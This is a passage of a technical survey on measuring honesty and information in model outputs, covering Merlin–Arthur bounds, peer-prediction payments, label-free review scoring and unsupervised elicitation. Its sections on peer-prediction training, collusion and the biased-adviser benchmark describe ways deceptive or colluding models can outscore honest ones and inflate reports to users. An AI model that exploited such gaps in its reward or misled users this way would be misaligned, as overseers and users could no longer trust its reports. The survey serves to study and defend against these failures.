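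The bound also depends on how well Merlin and Morgana do their jobs. If Merlin hides useful evidence by mistake, completeness falls and the bound is lower than necessary. Parcalabescu argues that a weak Morgana also only makes the score too low. Under the strict definition, this is true when Morgana fails to hide the evidence, because Arthur then answers correctly, which the score counts as a failure. But Morgana can also be weak by leaving only text that wouldn't mislead Arthur. If Morgana hid both clauses of the contract, Arthur could easily abstain, and soundness would look high even if the rule about writing would have misled him.

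The full theorem corrects for this by replacing s in the formula with κs/α, where α compares how often Morgana and Merlin succeed when the same evidence is available to both. With completeness and soundness of 95%, the certified amount is 0.53 bits if α is 1. If Morgana succeeds only a quarter as often as Merlin, the certified amount drops to 0.23 bits. Deiseroth and colleagues assume that α is about 1 because Morgana should be at least as strong as Merlin. Parcalabescu reports that AtMan's choices agree closely with an exhaustive search, which supports the assumption where such a search is possible. But AtMan scores sentences one at a time. If two sentences both state the deadline, hiding either one changes little, so Morgana may leave both in place.

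The other number, κ, measures whether evidence that is spread over many inputs in one class is concentrated in a few inputs of the other. In an example from Wäldchen and colleagues, one class has 100 pictures, each with a different fruit, and one picture with 100 different fish. The other class has 100 pictures with one of the fish each and one picture with all the fruit. Merlin can show a fruit for the first class and a fish for the second, which fails for only one picture in each class. Morgana can fool Arthur only on those same two pictures. Yet each fruit and each fish appears once in each class, so none of them carries information about the class. With κ set to 1, the formula would certify 0.86 bits when the true value is zero.

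*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* acknowledges that nobody can currently confirm κ is small for a real dataset. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) repeats the warning that a large κ permits high scores with uninformative evidence. On pairs of handwritten digits, Wäldchen and colleagues could measure the quality of the evidence directly, and the bound with κ and α set to 1 was always below that measured quality. Deiseroth and colleagues argue that a large κ is unlikely in question answering, but they do not measure it.

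The coin-toss interpretation needs no assumption about κ or α, but it certifies only that Arthur responds differently to the versions these particular procedures produce. Since training uses the same procedures, a test should also use a different way of removing evidence, such as having people edit the documents. Wäldchen and colleagues similarly suggest that an auditor bring a separate Morgana, at least as strong as the company's Merlin.

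Even a valid bit may reflect only whether the evidence is present. A model could check that the contract contains some deadline and then answer from its memory of typical contracts. It would be correct whenever the contract was typical and abstain whenever Morgana hid the clause, so it could score a full bit without using the number of days. Changing the limit from ten working days to twenty would reveal this, because the buyer's notice would then be in time and the correct answer would change.

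## Rewarding honest reports by the information they carry

Merlin–Arthur training needs questions with known answers, but many reports, such as a referee's opinion of a paper, have no answer key. Peer prediction rewards reporters without checking their reports against the truth. Several reporters answer the same questions, and each earns a payment that depends on how its reports relate to the others'.

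Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, propose paying each reporter the mutual information between its reports and a peer's. Two reporters who always say "good" earn nothing, because reports that never vary carry no information. Paying for agreement would fail because it would reward these two every time.

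### What the payment guarantees

Suppose two inspectors judge the same items, half of which are good. Each inspector is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The table shows how often they agree and how much each earns.

| What the inspectors do | Agreement | Payment, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Both report what they see | 82% | 0.32 |
| One tosses a coin for half of the goods | 66% | 0.08 |
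| One always says "good" | 50% | 0 |
| One swaps "good" and "bad" | 18% | 0.32 |
| Both swap "good" and "bad" | 82% | 0.32 |
| Both say "good" if the box is red (half are) | 100% | 1 |

Kong and Schoenebeck's argument takes one step. An inspector's strategy is a rule that turns a private observation X into a report. By the data processing inequality, no such rule can increase the information shared with the peer's report Y:

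I(strategy(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Honest reporting earns at least as much as any other strategy, whatever strategy the peer uses. If the peer is honest and a further technical condition holds, honest reporting earns strictly more than every other strategy except those that only relabel the answers.

The proof makes three assumptions:

- An inspector's report depends on the peer's only through the inspector's own observation. Inspectors who confer break this assumption.
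- The questions are similar and come in random order, so an inspector cannot use one rule for some kinds of question and another rule for the rest.
- There are infinitely many questions, because the payment comes from counting how often each pair of answers occurs. Two inspectors who toss coins share no information, but with only ten questions the counts would show about 0.09 bits on average.

The theorem shows that an inspector cannot gain by distorting what it saw, even if what it saw was wrong. Linking the payment to the truth requires the further assumption that the reporters' errors are independent once the truth is fixed. The peer's reports are then a noisy version of the truth, so an inspector's reports must contain at least as much information about the truth as about the peer's reports. In the example, they contain 0.53 bits about the truth and 0.32 bits about the peer's reports.

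### Swapped labels

An inspector who always swaps "good" and "bad" earns the same payment as an honest one, just as the constant liar described earlier conveys a full bit. So the payment rewards informative reports, whether or not they are honest.

Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no payment rule based only on the reports can always pay honesty more than swapping the words "good" and "bad". Suppose 70% of the items in one warehouse and 30% in another are good, and the inspectors see every item correctly. If everyone in the first warehouse is honest and everyone in the second swaps the words, 70% of the reports from each warehouse say "good", so the rule must pay the two groups equally. For the same reason, it must pay swappers in the first warehouse the same as honest inspectors in the second. A rule that paid honesty more than swapping in the first warehouse would therefore pay it less than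 swapping in the second.

Kong and Schoenebeck still consider the guarantee strong, because relabelling is unnatural, risky and no less work than telling the truth. That is reasonable for people who already share a language, but less reassuring for a model in training, because the reward does not discourage a relabelling that scores the same as the truth.

Something outside the objective has to establish what the words mean. A few items with known answers would be enough if the reporter behaves consistently. On ten such items, the honest inspector gets about nine right and the swapper about one. A trusted peer would also be enough. An earlier rule by Dasgupta and Ghosh, which Kong and Schoenebeck reinterpret, pays inspectors for how often they agree on the same item minus how often they agree on different items. Honest inspectors each earn 82 − 50 = 32 points, and a lone swapper loses 32.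 But if both inspectors swap, each still earns 32.

### Shared errors and collusion

In the last row of the table, two inspectors who ignore quality and report the color of the box earn three times as much as honest ones, which is worse than a swap. This is consistent with the theorem, because an inspector's observation includes everything it sees, and reporting all of it would earn at least as much as reporting color alone. When the report is a single word, the payment favors whatever the two inspectors can most easily see the same way.

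Language models can share errors without coordinating, because they learn from much the same text. Suppose two models always give the same answer to yes-or-no questions, half of the answers are "yes", and 70% are right. Their reports share one bit of information, but each contains only about 0.12 bits about the truth. If one of the models also knew the right answers, it would earn about 0.12 bits for giving them and 1 bit for repeating the shared mistakes.

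### Scoring text without an answer key

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, adapted the idea to written reviews. Their measure, GEM, asks how much easier it is to predict a reference review y after reading the candidate review x:

GEM = log p(y | x) − log p(y)

The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 computes both probabilities. The reference is another review, which need not be a good one. Before scoring, GPT-4o rewrites both reviews in a standard style so that a shared tone does not count as shared information. A variant, GEM-S, also conditions both probabilities on the paper's abstract, which removes credit for what anyone could learn from the abstract.

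Like any difference of two model losses, the result can be too high or too low. But only the first term affects how candidates rank against the same reference, because the second is the same for all of them.

Xu and colleagues compared GEM and GEM-S scores with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews of project proposals. The rank correlation was 0.43 for GEM and 0.48 for GEM-S, compared with 0.54 when GPT-4o graded the reviews directly. But GPT-4o's scores were easier to inflate. Replacing real human reviews of conference papers with ones that an AI had invented from the abstract alone raised GPT-4o's average score by 0.72 standard deviations, while it lowered GEM's by 0.19 and GEM-S's by 0.57. Adding the same meaningless sentences to every review raised GPT-4o's scores but not GEM's.

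GEM's ranking of reviewers depends on which information its designers subtract from the score. Several large language models beat the average human reviewer on GEM, and also on GEM-S when it subtracted the information in the abstract. When Xu and colleagues also subtracted the strengths and weaknesses that the reviewed paper's authors had stated in it, human reviewers came first. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models had been repeating those stated strengths and weaknesses, which human reviewers tend to leave out. They also warn that if every reference came from GPT-4o, GPT-4o might get the highest score without deserving it.

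Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, replace the KL divergence with total variation distance, which cannot exceed 1. They show a model two responses and ask whether both are about the same source. The score is

(share of true pairs accepted) + (share of mismatched pairs rejected) − 1

This is a lower bound on the total variation between true and mismatched pairs. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that a yes-or-no question is enough because total variation is the only measure in its family whose best possible critic gives just two answers. Robertson and Koyejo also extend McAllester and Stratos's sampling theorem to this family. For total variation, the limit on what a sample can certify is very close to 1, the highest possible value, so it is no obstacle.

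Robertson and Koyejo tested the score on ten sets of translations, summaries and paper reviews. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the responses, following about 30 instructions per set, some calling for faithful responses and others for manipulative or lazy ones. In nine of the sets, a pair of faithful responses scored above a pair with one bad response 70% to 77% of the time, where chance is 50%. On paper reviews the figure was 54%. The score also held up fairly well when they added patterns such as flipped capital letters to the responses. On one set of summaries, the figure fell from 77% to no lower than 71%, while the same model judging quality directly, with access to the source, scored between 54% and 67%.

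The added patterns raised the average score without adding anything useful. This is a mild form of the red-box problem, and Robertson and Koyejo say that their guarantee does not cover unhelpful overlap. They did not test an opponent who deliberately fills a response with such overlap.

Their scores for different kinds of paper review show how far the measure is from honesty:

| Kind of review | Same-source score | Judge who saw the paper | Judge who did not |
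|---|---|---|---|
| Written by human reviewers | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| AI, faithful | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| AI, results misreported | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| AI, methods misreported | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| AI, low effort | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

A review that misreports a paper's results is still obviously about that paper, so it scores almost as high as an accurate review and higher than the human reviews. The judge with access to the paper separated accurate reviews from misreporting ones more clearly. Robertson and Koyejo say that their score measures "information shared with peers, not correctness", and recommend using it alongside expert judgment.

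*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) treats both measures as members of one family and finds that they resist manipulation only up to the error in estimating the information. Earlier sections showed that this error can be large for long texts.

### Training by peer prediction

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) turns the payment into a training signal. Several models answer a question. A separate model, the expert, scores each answer by how much it helps the expert predict the others, using the same log-probability difference as GEM. DPO then trains a model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones.

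Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction. The answers came from four copies of Llama, one of them told to deceive, and the expert was a model with only 135 million parameters. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and outperformed training on the direct judgments of a 7-billion-parameter model. They used the known answers only to measure accuracy afterward.

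By their theorem, if all the models share the same beliefs about how answers relate, honest answering is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium scores higher. As in Kong and Schoenebeck's proof, a consistent swap can still score as high. The expert probably broke the tie in the experiment, because it reads answers in their ordinary sense and doesn't learn to reverse a liar's answers. If an expert expected the two inspectors from the example to agree 82% of the time, a lone swapper would score −1.08 bits instead of 0.32. The swap would not change the exact mutual information, so a critic that cannot adapt is an advantage here.

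This protection depends on what the peers report. If both inspectors swap, their reports still agree in the way the expert predicts, and both receive the full reward. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four copies of Llama. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored below the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored above them. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest copies scored higher when there were one or two deceivers, and the results were unclear when there were three. With the smaller expert, a copy that switched from deception to honesty while the others stayed the same also gained on average, even when all the others were deceivers. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not cover collusion.

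They found more generally that small experts resist deception better than large ones. They argue that a strong expert can work out the answer alone, while a weak one has to rely on what the other models tell it, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more. That would explain why a strong expert's scores are less closely related to correctness, but not why wrong answers would tend to score higher than correct ones. In one comparison, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, −0.04 with 3 billion and −0.16 with 7 billion. A 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24.

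The correlation between average score and average accuracy across groups of questions also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues advise choosing the expert by testing several on questions with known answers. This is sensible, but it again requires a small answer key, and an expert that works well for mathematics may reward wrong answers in other subjects.

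### Consistency in place of a peer

Another group of methods looks for the truth in a single model by searching for answers that are consistent with each other. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which presents each question to a model twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". Without using labels for the correct answers, it then trains a small classifier on the model's internal representations. The classifier's probability that "yes" is true, p⁺, and its probability that "no" is true, p⁻, should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0.

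A classifier with every verdict reversed satisfies both conditions equally well, so swapped labels are a problem here too. Features unrelated to truth are also a problem. Suppose a classifier accepts "yes" whenever the question mentions a river and "no" whenever it doesn't. Its probabilities always add up to 1 and it is always certain, so it gets a perfect score.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the method's consistency conditions. In their experiments, unsupervised methods found whichever feature was most prominent in the representations, and sometimes that feature was not knowledge. They expect later methods to have the same difficulty, for instance in distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would say.

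Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had more success with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization. It searches for a set of labels, such as "true" or "false" for each of many claims, that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another:

mutual predictability = Σ log p(label i | claim i, all the other claims and labels)

Despite its name, this sum differs from mutual information because it does not subtract how predictable each label is without the others. If every claim gets the label "true", each label becomes almost certain given the rest, and the sum approaches zero, its highest possible value, even though labels that never vary contain no information. Wen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to the same question "true".

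The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks a claim, adds the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, repairs any contradictions, and usually keeps the change only if the total score improves. Finally, the model trains on the labels it produced. Training on these labels matched training on correct labels for questions about common misconceptions and for checking math solutions. It beat training on labels from individual human annotators for judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless.

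Wen and colleagues also used the method to label 5,000 pairs of responses for a reward model, then used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding.

These results show that the most prominent feature is sometimes the wanted one, which does not refute Farquhar and colleagues. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem favored mentioning the sun. The ban on contradictions also can't always determine which answer is better. It requires that if A is better than B, then B is not better than A, but the verdicts still meet this requirement when every one of them is reversed. The choice between the original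 and reversed verdicts then depends on the model's prior understanding of "helpful", much as SAMI relies on a pretrained model's existing tendency to follow a prompt.

The theory in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats coherence as a preference for the behavior that is most likely as a whole under a pretrained model. This preference helps when correct behavior is also simple to describe in that model's terms. The paper counts the full pipeline as semi-supervised, since the pretrained model learned from human text. The theory explains how the method can work without labels, but it gives no way to check whether coherent answers are true when common beliefs are coherent but wrong.

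Neither training method rewards honesty itself, which would require comparing a model's statements with its beliefs. Qiu and colleagues come closest. Their deceptively trained model had previously given correct answers, so its recovery probably means it went back to reporting what it knew. But honest answers scored well mostly because the model's peers were honest and an expert was reading plain English. Internal Coherence Maximization brings out a concept the model already has, and a consistent liar could have the same concept.

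### Advisers that inflate the truth

Language models were both informative and inaccurate in a benchmark from *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi et al., 2026). The benchmark gives a model a number between 0 and 1, and the model sends a message to a user, who then picks a number. The user does best by picking the number the model was given, but the model is told that its own payoff is highest if the user picks that number plus a bias b.

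Economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed this game in 1982. If the user expects exaggeration, a self-interested adviser can credibly convey at most a rough range. With a bias of 0.12, the adviser can convey only whether the number is above or below 0.26.

The benchmark mainly measures how many distinct ranges the messages convey, with mutual information as a secondary check. Hasani Balyani and colleagues fit a decoder that turns each message into the user's best guess. They sort the true numbers and the guesses into 20 bins each, then divide the mutual information between the binned values by the entropy of the true number's bin. A score of 1 means the message reveals the bin completely. The table gives the average for seven models and leaves out an eighth that too often failed to follow the required format.

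| Bias | Models | Crawford and Sobel's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

The models revealed far more than the theory predicts, but they typically did so by stating the true number plus their bias. For example, a model with a bias of 0.12 reports 0.62 when the true number is 0.50. The score stays high because a user who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the true number, but a user who trusts the message is wrong by 0.12 every time.

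Even that trusting user does better with the inflated number than with a truthful but vague adviser. The inflated number gives a squared error of 0.0144, while an adviser who correctly says only whether the true number is above or below 0.26 leaves an average squared error of 0.0352. An informative falsehood can therefore be more useful than an honest statement, which is a reason to measure informativeness and honesty separately.

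The score also depends on the decoder. In another version, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many ranges the theory predicts. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 named the correct ranges in 80% of its messages, but its score was 0.17. The decoder had treated labels such as "Interval 7" and endpoints such as 0.51 as points on the same scale. With a corrected decoder, the same messages scored 0.54.

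Telling the models to be honest rather than to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference. Mutual information would be a poor way to detect such a difference, because adding a constant to every report doesn't change the mutual information. Here the true number is known, so a researcher can measure honesty by subtracting the true number from the reported one.
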